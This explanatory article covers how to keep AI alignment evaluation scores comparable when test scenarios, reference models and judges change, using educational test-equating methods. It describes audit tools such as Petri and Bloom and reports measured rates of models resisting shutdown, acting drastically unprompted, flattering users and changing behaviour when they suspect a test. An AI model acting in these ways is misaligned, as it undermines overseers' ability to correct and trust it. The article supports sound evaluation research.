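# Keeping alignment evaluation scores comparable as reference models and judges change

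## What is an alignment score, and what must stay fixed for two scores to be compared?

An alignment evaluation tests how a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, behaves towards the people who use it. Researchers give the model under test, called the target model, a set of prompts or staged situations and score what it writes and does. Human raters are slow and expensive. In *AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a thousand human comparisons between two answers cost about $300. The same number from OpenAI's GPT-4 cost under $14, and GPT-4 matched the majority verdict of the human raters 69% of the time, against 66% for a single human rater. Because of results like these, a second language model now does much of the scoring. That model, together with its prompt and scoring rubric, is called the judge.

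Few parts of such a test last. Test prompts leak or become too easy, and the judge is a product that its maker will eventually replace. So a model that scores 80% this year may behave no better than one that scored 70% last year. Exam boards face the same problem because they set new questions every year, and they have methods for dealing with it. The strictest, equating, makes scores from two versions of a test interchangeable. Whether anything similar can work for language models depends first on what goes into a score.

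### Two meanings of "alignment"

In one sense of the word, a model is aligned to the extent that people like its answers. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto measure alignment in this sense by estimating which answer a person would pick. AlpacaEval uses 805 fixed instructions, chosen to resemble what users typed into an early chatbot demonstration. Arena-Hard-Auto uses 500 difficult prompts filtered from 200,000 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*). AlpacaEval's developers warn that it measures how well a model follows instructions and leaves out the harm a model could do.

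The other use concerns conduct that matters for safety. In October 2025 the AI developer Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that tests for deception, cooperation with harmful requests, attempts to avoid being shut down, and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). Petri needs a third model, the auditor, besides the target and the judge. The auditor reads a short written scenario, plays the user, invents the results of any software tools the target calls, and keeps the conversation going for many turns. The judge then reads the transcript.

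The two senses of alignment can conflict. A flattering answer, for example, may win a preference comparison but count as sycophancy in a safety audit. Both kinds of evaluation use much the same methods, though, and have much the same problems when scores are compared over time.

### Ratings, rates and win rates

Most published scores take one of three forms. The simplest is an average rating. In the first Petri results, the judge scored each transcript from 0 to 1 for "misaligned behavior", where lower is better. Anthropic reported an average of about 0.15 for its own Claude Sonnet 4.5, while GPT-4o and three other models averaged between 0.42 and 0.44. Scales vary from one audit to another. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of a later Anthropic audit, gives Claude Mythos Preview about 1.4 for misaligned behavior on a scale of 1 to 10.

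A rate measures how often a behaviour appears. Bloom, a companion tool to Petri, generates many scenarios for one behaviour, and Anthropic reports the share of runs that the judge rates 7 out of 10 or higher. On self-preservation, that share was 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.87 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because of the cut-off, four transcripts rated 5, 5, 5 and 5 have a rate of zero and four rated 1, 1, 9 and 9 have a rate of one half, although both sets have the same average. Anthropic does not always use 7. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic used a cut-off of 6 when it reported that Claude Mythos 5.2's suspicion of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts.

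Win rates involve a second set of answers. A reference model answers every prompt that the target model answers, and the judge picks the better of the two. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the win rate of a target model *m* over a reference model *b* as an expected preference, which over *N* prompts amounts to

$$\text{win rate}(m,b) = 100\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(z_{m,i},\, z_{b,i},\, x_i)$$

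Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $z_{m,i}$ and $z_{b,i}$ are the two answers to it, and $f$ is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the judge prefers the target model's answer, 0 if it prefers the other, or a probability in between. If the judge prefers the target model on 483 of the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, the win rate is 60%. A reference model scores 50% against itself. In Arena-Hard-Auto, the judge rates the strength of its preference on a five-point scale and sees each pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, which makes 1,000 judgments per target model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists average scores against a 2023 version of GPT-4 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's o1-mini scores 0.79 and Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.46.

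### The five components of a score

Any alignment score depends on the target model, the items (the prompts or scenarios), the reference model if there is one, the judge model, and the rest of the setup. The rest of the setup includes the judge's prompt, the sampling settings that control how much randomness goes into each answer, the auditor, and the code that turns the judge's text into a number. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) adds the rule for combining several verdicts. In one of the paper's experiments, the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict.

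Small choices in the setup can change a score a lot. Dubois and colleagues took the AlpacaEval reference model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that scores 50% by definition, and told it to answer with as much detail as possible. Its win rate rose to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%. The 805 instructions, the judge and the stored reference answers stayed the same.

New target models are the reason for testing at all. The other components change for reasons of their own.

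Li, Chiang and colleagues give two reasons that test items become less useful over time: models improve until a fixed test no longer separates them (saturation), and developers end up training new models on the test prompts. In safety scenarios, capable models also often notice that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote existing scenarios to make them more realistic, added a filter that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting, and added 70 new scenarios, for a total of 181. Together, the rewriting and the filter cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of the test by a median of 47%. They also lowered several models' scores for "unprompted initiative", meaning drastic action that nobody had asked for. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the temptations, probably because they were now too well hidden.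 A reader who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models had become more restrained.

Reference models become too weak to be useful. *AlpacaEval* first used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as its reference, but GPT-4 beat that model 95.3% of the time, which left later models almost no room to score higher. In January 2024, *AlpacaEval* replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo to make the test harder. The same release also changed the judge, partly because the new judge cost about half as much.

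A team may also switch judges to get a more accurate one. When Anthropic compared eleven candidate judges for Bloom with human labels on 40 transcripts, the rank correlation with the human scores ranged from 0.23 for the worst judge to 0.86 for the best. In January 2026, Petri's judges were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. According to *Petri*, a third-party summary, newer versions had replaced all three by the time Claude Mythos Preview was tested that spring, and both auditors were new too. In Petri 3.0, Anthropic also separated the auditor from the target model in the software and added an option to run tests with the same software and instructions that a model has in real use.

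Evaluators sometimes have to replace a reference model or judge because it is no longer available. Companies retire old models, and governments can intervene. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that earlier versions of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models went offline after government directives. If a reference model becomes unavailable, evaluators can still use its stored answers for old items, but they cannot get its answers to new ones. They cannot use an unavailable judge to score anything again.

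### One rise, three explanations

Suppose a developer tests honesty with 200 scenarios, 100 easy and 100 hard. In the first year, its model passes 90 of the easy ones and 50 of the hard ones, 140 in all, so the developer reports a score of 70%. The next year's model scores 80%, and there are at least three possible explanations for the increase.

The new model may be more honest. With the same scenarios and judge, it passes 95 easy scenarios and 65 hard ones, for a total of 160 out of 200.

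Or the scenarios may be easier. Fifty of the hard ones had leaked, and the developer replaced them with fifty that turned out to be easy. The new model is as honest as the old one, passing 90% of easy scenarios and 50% of hard ones. With 150 easy scenarios and 50 hard ones, it passes 135 easy and 25 hard, again 160 in total.

Or the judge may be more lenient. Of the 60 failures in the first year, 20 were evasive answers rather than outright lies. The new model gives just as many evasive answers, but the new judge passes them, so the score rises from 140 to 160.

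Chance could also contribute, since each of these percentages has a standard error of about three points. Several causes can act at once. For example, a model that has become less honest can still score higher if the judge has become lenient enough.

On the first version of AlpacaEval, an entry labelled "gpt4" had a win rate of 95.3%. On the second, Dubois and colleagues list an entry with the same label at 23.6%. The set of instructions was the same size and came from the same source, but the second version used a much stronger reference model and a new judge. The two win rates alone don't show how much of the 72-point fall came from each change.

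Separating the causes takes something that stays the same from one version to the next, and there are two different things to keep. An anchor item is a prompt or scenario that stays in the test unchanged, so that new target models face it as old ones did. An anchor response is a stored answer or transcript that every new judge scores again. In the honesty example, the developer could keep all 200 original scenarios as anchor items and all 200 first-year transcripts as anchor responses, and have the second-year judge score both sets:

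| What really changed | Reported second-year score | First-year transcripts, scored again | New model on the original scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is more honest | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| The scenarios are easier | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| The judge is more lenient | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Each explanation implies a different pattern of scores. The score on an anchor item can change because of the target model or the judge, so anchor items alone are not enough to distinguish the explanation in the first row from the one in the third. The score on an anchor response can change only because of the judge or its setup, since the response is already recorded. For a win rate, the record must also include the reference model's answer. Anchor items have another weakness in tools like Petri, where the auditor improvises the conversation from a starting scenario. A different auditor gives the target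 model a different conversation, even if the scenario is word for word the same.

### Ranks, differences and levels

How much must stay fixed depends on what someone wants to conclude. Let *s* be a model's score on the old version of a test, and suppose that the same model, behaving in the same way, would score *g(s)* on the new version. If *g* is increasing, the models keep their order. The gaps between models stay the same only if *g* adds the same constant to every score. Absolute levels are comparable only if every model would get the same score on both versions, so that *g(s)* = *s*.

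The lenient judge from the honesty example passes a third of what the old judge failed. If it does so for every model, a model that scored 70% now scores 80%, and one that scored 40% now scores 60%. Their order stays the same, but the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 20, although neither model has changed.

Ranks are the most robust of the three, and some evidence suggests they hold up in practice. When Anthropic varied the length of conversations, the number of examples and the judge's reasoning effort in a Bloom test of whether models favour themselves, the absolute figures changed, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased every time. That test covered only one behaviour and four models. Ranks also depend on a single function *g* fitting all the models. Suppose a third model scored 66% on the honesty test, and half of its failures were evasions. The lenient judge would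 raise its score to 83%, above the model that used to be ahead of it. Something similar happened when Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval for the judge's preference for long answers. One version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places, although its answers had not changed.

Developers make all these kinds of comparison when they release a model. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, which is a claim about rank. Two months later it described Claude Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour, and "slight" makes that a claim about a difference. Both claims can hold if Anthropic runs the old and new models through the same version of the audit with the same judge. If it takes the older scores from earlier reports, the claim about rank requires the same *g* for all the models, and the claim about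 a difference requires that *g* to preserve the gaps between scores.

Claims about absolute scores are the hardest to defend, even within one version of a test. Anthropic advises in *Petri 2.0* that scores be read mainly in relative terms, because the absolute values depend on how many of the scenarios could provoke a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. Adding 181 scenarios in which no model would have cause to deceive anyone would halve every model's average deception score. A rule such as "release the model only if the judge flags fewer than 5% of transcripts" depends on an absolute score, so it keeps its meaning only while the items, the judge and the setup stay as they were when someone chose the 5%.

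## How do educational tests keep scores comparable from year to year?

An exam board can't set the same paper twice, because candidates would soon learn the questions. Each year it writes a new version, or form, to the same specification, and the new form usually turns out a little easier or harder than the last. Equating adjusts scores for that difference. *The biggest equating study in the world… ever* (Benton and Carroll, 2025) gives an example in which 32 on form X equates to 37 on form Y, so a candidate who scores 32 on X has done as well as one who scores 37 on Y.

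Equating means trying to estimate the function *g* from the previous section, which turns old scores into new ones, and then undoing it. The public rarely sees this happen. The SAT, an American college admissions test, reports scores from 200 to 800, and every new form has its own table for converting raw marks to that scale. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) recommends ranges like this one partly because people are unlikely to mistake a score such as 640 for the number of correct answers.

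### Three ways to convert a score

Suppose one large group of students takes two forms of a test, each marked out of 100. On form X their mean is 62 and their standard deviation (SD) is 10. On form Y their mean is 58 and their SD is 8. The same students took both forms, so the differences come from the forms.

The simplest conversion, mean equating, moves every score by the difference between the means:

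$$y = x - \mu_X + \mu_Y$$

A score of 72 on X becomes 68 on Y. This treats form Y as four marks harder for everyone, but the smaller SD suggests that the gap between the forms is wider for strong students than for weak ones. Linear equating allows for that. It matches scores that lie the same number of SDs from their means:

$$y = \mu_Y + \frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}\,(x-\mu_X)$$

A score of 72 on X, one SD above the mean, now becomes 58 + 0.8 × 10 = 66 on Y. A score of 52 becomes 50, so the forms differ by six marks at 72 and by two marks at 52.

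A straight line can go wrong near the ends of the scale. By the same formula, a perfect 100 on Y corresponds to 114.5 on X, which has only 100 marks. Equipercentile equating drops the straight line and matches ranks. If *F(x)* is the proportion of students who score *x* or less on form X, and *G* is the same function for form Y, then

$$y = G^{-1}\big(F(x)\big)$$

If 84% of students score 72 or less on X, the equivalent score on Y is the one that 84% score at or below. When the two score distributions have the same shape, this method gives the same answer as linear equating. When they don't, the conversion is a curve instead of a straight line. The method needs far more data than linear equating because it estimates both full distributions instead of two means and two SDs. Analysts usually smooth the distributions first, so that a chance gap at 71 marks doesn't put a kink in the conversion.

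### What makes a conversion an equating

Anyone can run these formulas on any two sets of scores, even scores in French and physics, but whether the result counts as equating depends on the tests. The weakest kind of link is a prediction. If scores on X and Y have a correlation of 0.8, the best prediction for a student with 72 on X is 64.4 on Y. This is lower than the equated 66 because a high score is partly luck, and the luck won't carry over to Y. Predicting back from 64.4 on Y gives 68.4 on X rather than the original 72, so predictions can't serve as a conversion table, which has to work in both directions.

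A concordance is stronger. It matches the score distributions of two tests that measure similar but not identical things, and the resulting table converts scores in either direction. American colleges use one to compare scores on the SAT and its rival, the ACT. The table shows which scores are equally hard to achieve, but Benton and Carroll point out that these scores need not represent the same knowledge and skills. A table that is right for one group of students may also be wrong for another.

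Equating is the top rung of this ladder, and textbooks usually list five requirements for it:

- Both forms measure the same construct, meaning the same ability or trait.
- Both forms are equally reliable.
- The conversion is symmetric, so that converting from X to Y and back returns the original score.
- Equity holds, which means that no test taker has a reason to prefer one form to the other once the scores are equated.
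- The conversion is the same in every population, so that it makes no difference whether boys or girls, or this year's or last year's students, supplied the data.

Test forms need equal reliability so that no student has reason to prefer one form over another, a requirement called equity. A student who deserves to fall just short of the pass mark is better off with a short, noisy form, which offers more chance of a lucky pass, while a student who deserves to pass comfortably is better off with a long one. Matching the means and SDs of the two forms doesn't remove this difference. The psychometrician Frederic Lord argued in 1980 that real forms can satisfy equity exactly only if they are already so alike that they don't need equating. Exam boards try to come close to meeting these requirements, mostly by building each form to the same blueprint before the exam.

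### Who takes which form

The example assumed that one group took both forms, which Moses lists as the single-group design. This design is efficient because each student is compared with themselves. With 200 students and a correlation of 0.8 between their scores on the two forms, the difference between the means has a standard error of about 0.4 marks. But students may be tired by the second form or have learned from the first, so a common variant gives half of them X first and the other half Y first.

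Alternatively, the board can assign the forms at random, so that two groups of similar ability take one each. Nobody has to sit two exams, but chance differences between the groups add to the error. Two groups of 200 give a standard error of about 0.9 marks, more than twice as large.

Neither design suits a yearly exam, because last year's students are no longer available and this year's may be better or worse. Boards then use anchor items, which are questions that appear on both forms. This design is called "nonequivalent groups with anchor test", or NEAT. Benton's *Simultaneous linear equating for scenarios with optional test versions* describes one of the simplest methods, chained linear equating, which converts scores on form X to scores on the anchor, and then converts those to scores on form Y.

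Take the same means and SDs as before, but suppose that last year's students took X and this year's took Y. Both years also answered the same set of anchor questions:

| | Own form, mean (SD) | Anchor, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's students (form X) | 62 (10) | 14 (4) |
| This year's students (form Y) | 58 (8) | 12 (4) |

A score of 72 on X is one SD above last year's mean, which corresponds to 18 on the anchor. Among this year's students, 18 on the anchor is 1.5 SDs above the mean, which corresponds to 58 + 1.5 × 8 = 70 on Y. So 72 on X is equivalent to 70 on Y, not 66. By the same steps, last year's average student, with 62 on X and 14 on the anchor, would have scored 62 on Y. The two forms are therefore equally hard on average for last year's students, so the four-mark drop came entirely from this year's students being weaker.

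This result depends on the assumption that the relation between the anchor and each form is the same in both groups. No one can check this assumption directly, because nobody in last year's group took form Y.

### Choosing the anchor items

Because the whole comparison depends on the anchor, boards are fairly strict about choosing its items. A common rule of thumb is that anchor items should make up at least a fifth of the test. They should also have the same mix of topics as the full test and a similar spread of difficulty. If algebra makes up a third of the exam but none of the anchor, an improvement in algebra teaching will look like easier questions.

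In *An Empirical Investigation of Item-Pool and Year-to-Year Equating Plans*, Liang, Koo and colleagues (2017) studied a state mathematics test with 60 to 70 questions per grade, of which 15 to 32 were anchors. These anchors were external, so they didn't count towards a student's score. Internal anchors do count, which saves testing time. Liang and colleagues advise keeping each anchor at about the same position in the test as before, since students can be tired or short of time by the end.

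A question's difficulty can change even if its wording doesn't. The question may leak, or students may learn the answer outside school. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a question about acid rain that stayed in a national science assessment from 1978 to 1988. It became easier, presumably because acid rain was so often in the news and not because students had become better at science. Analysts therefore compare the old and new difficulty of every anchor question and usually drop any that has changed much more than the rest. Dropping questions doesn't solve the problem if most of the anchors change together.

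### Item response theory

The methods so far use total scores. Item response theory (IRT) models the answer to each question, which makes it possible to build a form out of questions that have never appeared together before. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which gives each student an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b_i$:

$$P_i(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b_i)}}$$

The log-odds of a correct answer are simply $\theta - b_i$. A student whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of getting it right, one unit more of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a_i$, which describes how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones:

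$$P_i(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

A student one unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly when $a_i=2$, but only a 62% chance when $a_i=0.5$. A three-parameter model also allows for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

The choice of model can affect students' scores. Under the Rasch model, the number of correct answers contains all the information the test provides about a student's ability. Under the two-parameter model, questions with high discrimination count for more, so two students with 40 correct answers each can receive different scores. Moses notes that the richer models fit real data better but are harder to explain to test takers, and that it is unfair for some questions to count more if nobody has told the students which ones.

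Neither formula determines where zero is. Add 5 to every ability and every difficulty, and each difference $\theta - b_i$ stays the same, so every predicted chance does too. The two-parameter model leaves the size of the unit open as well. For any positive *A* and any *B*, the replacements

$$\theta^*=A\theta+B,\qquad b_i^*=Ab_i+B,\qquad a_i^*=a_i/A$$

give exactly the same predictions, because the *A*s and *B*s cancel. Software settles the matter by convention, typically by giving the students in the data a mean ability of 0 and an SD of 1. If an analyst fits the model to each year's data separately, the average student gets a 0 both times, even if students have improved a great deal in between.

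Anchor items solve this problem because they get a difficulty in both fits. If the questions themselves haven't changed, any systematic difference between the two sets of difficulties is a difference between the scales. The mean/sigma method reads *A* and *B* off the anchors' means and SDs:

$$A=\frac{\sigma(b_{\text{old}})}{\sigma(b_{\text{new}})},\qquad B=\mu(b_{\text{old}})-A\,\mu(b_{\text{new}})$$

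Suppose ten anchors had a mean difficulty of 0.2 last year and 0.5 this year, with the same SD. Then *A* = 1 and *B* = −0.3. The anchors look 0.3 units harder only because each year's scale sets the average student's ability at zero, and this year's average student is weaker. To put the new results on the old scale, the analyst subtracts 0.3 from every new ability and difficulty. A new question with a difficulty of 0.8 becomes 0.5, and this year's average ability becomes −0.3. Without the anchors, the analyst would have reported an average ability of 0 in both years. On a question with a difficulty of 0 on the old scale, the average student's chance of success has fallen from 50% to 43%.

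Now suppose that one of the ten anchors leaked, and its difficulty this year is 1.5 units lower than it would otherwise have been. The mean difficulty of the anchors falls from 0.5 to 0.35, and *B* becomes −0.15, so the leaked question hides half of the decline.

The mean/sigma method has another weakness. Very easy and very hard questions have poorly estimated difficulties, and these extreme values have a large effect on the SD. The Stocking–Lord method instead compares the total anchor score that each set of estimates predicts for a student of given ability. It picks the *A* and *B* that bring the two predictions as close together as possible over a range of abilities $\theta_k$:

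$$\min_{A,B}\ \sum_k\Big[\sum_j P\big(\theta_k;\,a_j^{\text{old}},\,b_j^{\text{old}}\big)-\sum_j P\big(\theta_k;\,a_j^{\text{new}}/A,\;A\,b_j^{\text{new}}+B\big)\Big]^2$$

The inner sums run over the anchors. If almost everyone gets a question right, an error in its estimated difficulty barely changes the predicted total, so it has little effect on the result.

Two other approaches avoid the separate conversion. In fixed parameter calibration, the analyst holds the anchors at their old values while fitting the model to the new data, which puts the new questions directly on the old scale. But if an anchor has really changed, the model can't adjust its value, and the error will spread to the other estimates. In concurrent estimation, the analyst fits one model to both years' data and gives each anchor a single difficulty.

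### Which method works best?

Practitioners had little evidence for choosing among the many methods, because each new one had been tested mainly by its inventors on one or two datasets. Benton and Carroll, who work for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, compared 69 methods on 1,000 real exams from 2009 to 2023. At least 5,000 candidates had taken each exam, and about two thirds of the exams were in mathematics and science.

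For each exam, Benton and Carroll divided the questions into two artificial forms with some questions in common. Every candidate had answered every question, so the researchers could calculate the true conversion between the forms by equipercentile equating on the full data. They then drew one sample of candidates for each form, kept only those candidates' answers to that form, and tested how close each of the 69 techniques came to the true conversion.

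Benton and Carroll tested 60 scenarios by varying the sample size, the share of questions common to both forms, and the difference in ability between the two groups. The samples had 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 candidates per form. The shared questions made up 18%, 25%, 33% or 40% of each form. The groups were either random, moderately different in ability (by 0.4 SDs on average) or very different (by 0.8 SDs). To make the groups differ, they picked a question that about half the candidates got right, put those who got it right in one group and the rest in the other, and then removed that question from the data. For the moderate difference, they also selected half the candidates at random and reassigned them to the two groups by chance.

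The table shows the most accurate technique in nine of the cases, all with 25% of the questions in common. The error is the average distance from the true conversion, as a percentage of the maximum mark.

| Difference between groups | 50 per form | 500 per form | 2,000 per form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random groups) | Odds-transform, 2.1% | Smoothed equipercentile, 0.9% | Smoothed equipercentile, 0.4% |
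| Moderate | Odds-transform, 2.6% | Generalised partial credit, 1.2% | Generalised partial credit, 0.8% |
| Large | Rasch partial credit, 2.9% | Generalised partial credit, 1.7% | Generalised partial credit, 1.4% |

The partial credit model extends the Rasch model to questions worth several marks, and the generalised version also lets discrimination vary between questions. Benton and Carroll invented odds-transform equating, which uses a smooth curve that maps zero to zero, the maximum to the maximum and the mean to the mean. This avoids impossible results like the 114.5 above.

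So richer models do better than simple methods only when there are enough candidates to estimate them. With 50 or 100 candidates, the richer models occasionally failed badly, probably because the fitting software hadn't converged. The choice among the better techniques rarely mattered much, since the top three in a scenario often differed by a tenth of a percentage point or less. Benton and Carroll suggest the Rasch partial credit model as a good default. For 47 of the 69 techniques, at least one specific alternative did better in all 60 scenarios. One of the 47 was making no adjustment at all, which did worse than 38 other techniques every time.

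The difference between the groups was harder to overcome than a lack of data. Frequency estimation, one of the classical techniques in the study, weights the two groups so that their anchor scores match and then compares percentiles. With 2,000 candidates per form and an 18% overlap, its typical error (without smoothing) was 0.5% for random groups and 6.5% for very different ones. With only 50 candidates per form, the error for very different groups was 8.1%, so forty times as much data reduced it by only 1.6 percentage points. Raising the overlap to 40% with the larger sample cut the error from 6.5% to 3.3%. The likely reason is that a short anchor is a noisy measure of ability. If a candidate from the strong group and one from the weak group have the same anchor score, the first was probably a little unlucky and the second a little lucky. Matching the groups on anchor scores therefore removes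 only part of the difference between them, even with a larger sample.

Both artificial forms came from a single exam, so both groups saw every anchor question with the same wording and surrounding questions, on the same exam day. The study therefore shows how well the statistics work when these conditions are identical. Real equating is harder because they can differ between groups.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

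Anchors did not work as expected in the 1986 National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American students to track changes in achievement over time. Reading scores fell steeply from 1984 to 1986 among 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds. NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, did not believe the results. If the drops were real, he said, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that test publishers and state officials had seen no similar decline on their own tests. NAEP held back its report on reading trends.

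The first investigation, by Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. Investigators also considered the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing, but found no evidence that it had affected scores. That left several changes to the assessment itself, each of which had seemed harmless. The test had reused questions from 1984 in a different order and among different material. According to Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, a government panel under Edward Haertel of Stanford University also found that the test had taken place 22 days earlier in the year and that students had to answer more background questions.

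Beaton and colleagues could not say how much these changes had mattered. The 1984 students had taken the 1984 version and the 1986 students had taken the 1986 version, so the existing data could not separate differences between the students from differences between the versions. In 1988, NAEP therefore gave both versions to samples of that year's students, so that any difference in results would have to come from the versions.

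*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reports the analysis, and *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) summarises its conclusions. Reading performance had declined only slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, and by 1988 it was back at its 1984 level. The steep falls probably resulted from asking old questions in a new context. Zwick and colleagues still said the results were not fully understood, and NAEP left 1986 out of its published trends.

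Jeanne Chall, a reading researcher at Harvard and a member of Haertel's panel, argued in 1988 that the declines were real rather than caused by the test, and pointed to schools that had moved away from phonics. Haertel replied that curricula don't change that fast. Scores had also recovered by 1988, which counts against Chall's explanation, since a decline caused by years of different teaching should not vanish in two. The panel also thought that the 1984 results might have been unusually high. School reforms in 1983 may have pushed more weak students to drop out, which would have raised the average of the 17-year-olds who remained. The panel found a much wider spread between strong and weak students in 1986 than in 1984, which suggests that the changes to the test had hurt weak readers most. In that case, no single correction, such as adding a fixed number of points to every score, would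 have repaired the results.

Zwick and colleagues drew a lesson that testing specialists still quote: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP took this literally. According to Kolen, it separated its long-term trend assessment, which keeps the same booklets and procedures from one round to the next, from a main assessment that can follow changes in what schools teach. As a result, the trend assessment reflects an increasingly dated view of the curriculum, and scores from the two are not directly comparable. One alternative that Kolen favours is to use a single assessment and run the old and new versions side by side whenever something changes, before any strange result needs explaining. NAEP made a similar comparison in 1988, but only after such a result had appeared.

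### Scale drift

A yearly exam needs a new equating each year, and even a properly done equating has a small error. If the board links 2026 to 2025, 2025 to 2024 and so on back to the first form, the errors add up. The same reported score then slowly comes to represent a different level of performance, which is called scale drift.

How fast this happens depends on the kind of error. Independent random errors partly cancel, so if each link has a standard error of *s*, a chain of *n* links has a standard error of $s\sqrt{n}$. A standard error of one mark per link therefore grows to three marks after nine years. A bias that goes the same way each time adds up in full, so half a mark per link becomes 4.5 marks after nine years, and testing more students won't reduce it. The anchor problems described above can easily produce such a bias, for example if a few questions leak every year. Essay exam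 scores can also drift because human raters may become harsher or more lenient over time.

Boards can shorten the chain by keeping a pool of old questions whose difficulties are all on one scale. Each new form then takes its anchors from the pool and links to the scale in a single step. Leaks are also less of a worry, because the anchors needn't all come from last year's form. Liang and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of the 50 US states and found that about 42% used an item pool and 32% linked each year to the year before. The scale can still drift with a pool, because analysts keep adding questions, retiring others and updating the difficulties, and each update can move the scale a little.

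Liang and colleagues applied both plans to the same mathematics tests from 2007 to 2010, with roughly 200,000 students per grade each year. For third grade, on a scale from 100 to 500, the average student's score differed between the plans by 0.02 points in 2007, 1.9 points in both 2008 and 2009, and 0.05 points in 2010. The gap appeared at the first link and had closed by the third, so there is no sign that the plans drift steadily apart. But the comparison covers only three links, and more than half of the anchors were the same under both plans. It would not have revealed a shared anchor that had leaked or gone stale, because that anchor would have moved both scales in the same direction.

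## Can repeated items link one version of an alignment evaluation to the next?

Suppose a safety team replaces a third of its scenarios every year and keeps the rest. The scenarios it keeps can serve as anchor items, like the repeated questions in a yearly exam. Stored anchor responses can help detect a change in the judge, so we can assume for now that the judge stays the same. Comparing scores between versions then depends only on the anchor items.

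### The "Growing Pains" method

*Growing Pains* (2026), by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, shows in detail how such a link can work for language models. New benchmarks keep appearing and nobody runs every model on all of them, so the averages of two models often come from different questions. The method uses a form of item response theory (IRT) with several abilities instead of one. A model's level is a list of numbers $\theta$, and its chance of answering item *i* correctly is

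$$P_i(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\theta+d_i)}}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_i$ describes how strongly the item depends on each ability, and $d_i$ describes how easy it is. With a single ability this is the two-parameter model again, with $d_i=-a_ib_i$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the IRT model to a first benchmark, using the answers of a large pool of models.
2. Group items with similar fitted values and take the most typical item from each group as an anchor. The anchors keep these values from then on.
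3. When a new benchmark arrives, fit its items while holding the old anchors fixed, and choose anchors from it in the same way.
4. Give each new model only the anchors. Find the $\theta$ that makes its answers most likely, and use it to predict the model's accuracy on the full benchmarks.

Analysts could instead refit everything whenever they add a benchmark. That would shift the scale each time, so old levels would no longer be comparable with new ones, and each refit would take more work than the last.

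Habba and colleagues tested the method with 395 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and with 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They added the benchmarks one at a time in random order. With 100 anchors per benchmark, the predicted accuracy was off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error did not grow as the chain got longer. Refitting everything did not make the predictions more accurate.

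The predicted order of the models was also close to the true one. On the leaderboard, the rank correlation was 0.88 with 25 anchors per benchmark and 0.94 with 100. Averaging scores on a random sample of the same size gave 0.82 and 0.91. On MMLU, 100 anchors gave 0.98 with either method, but some MMLU subjects have only 100 questions.

All of these questions have right answers, so no judge was involved. Habba and colleagues also simulated the passage of time by shuffling benchmarks whose results already existed, so no anchor could leak or go stale between steps. Like Benton and Carroll's study of exams, the experiment shows that the statistics work when the anchors are stable, but alignment scenarios may not be stable anchors.

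### Does an alignment evaluation measure one thing?

Repeated items, or anchors, can link new items to an earlier version only if both depend on the same underlying traits. A mixed set of anchors may be enough if honesty and resistance to manipulation rise and fall together, but otherwise each trait needs its own anchors.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) ran 24 models from nine developers through 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from sycophancy to long-term sabotage. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 37 behaviour scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for 60.2% of the variation, and the next component for only 7.8%. Nearly all the correlations between pairs of behaviours (95.3%) were positive. Petrova and Burden call the result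 a general alignment factor and compare it to the general factor in human intelligence tests.

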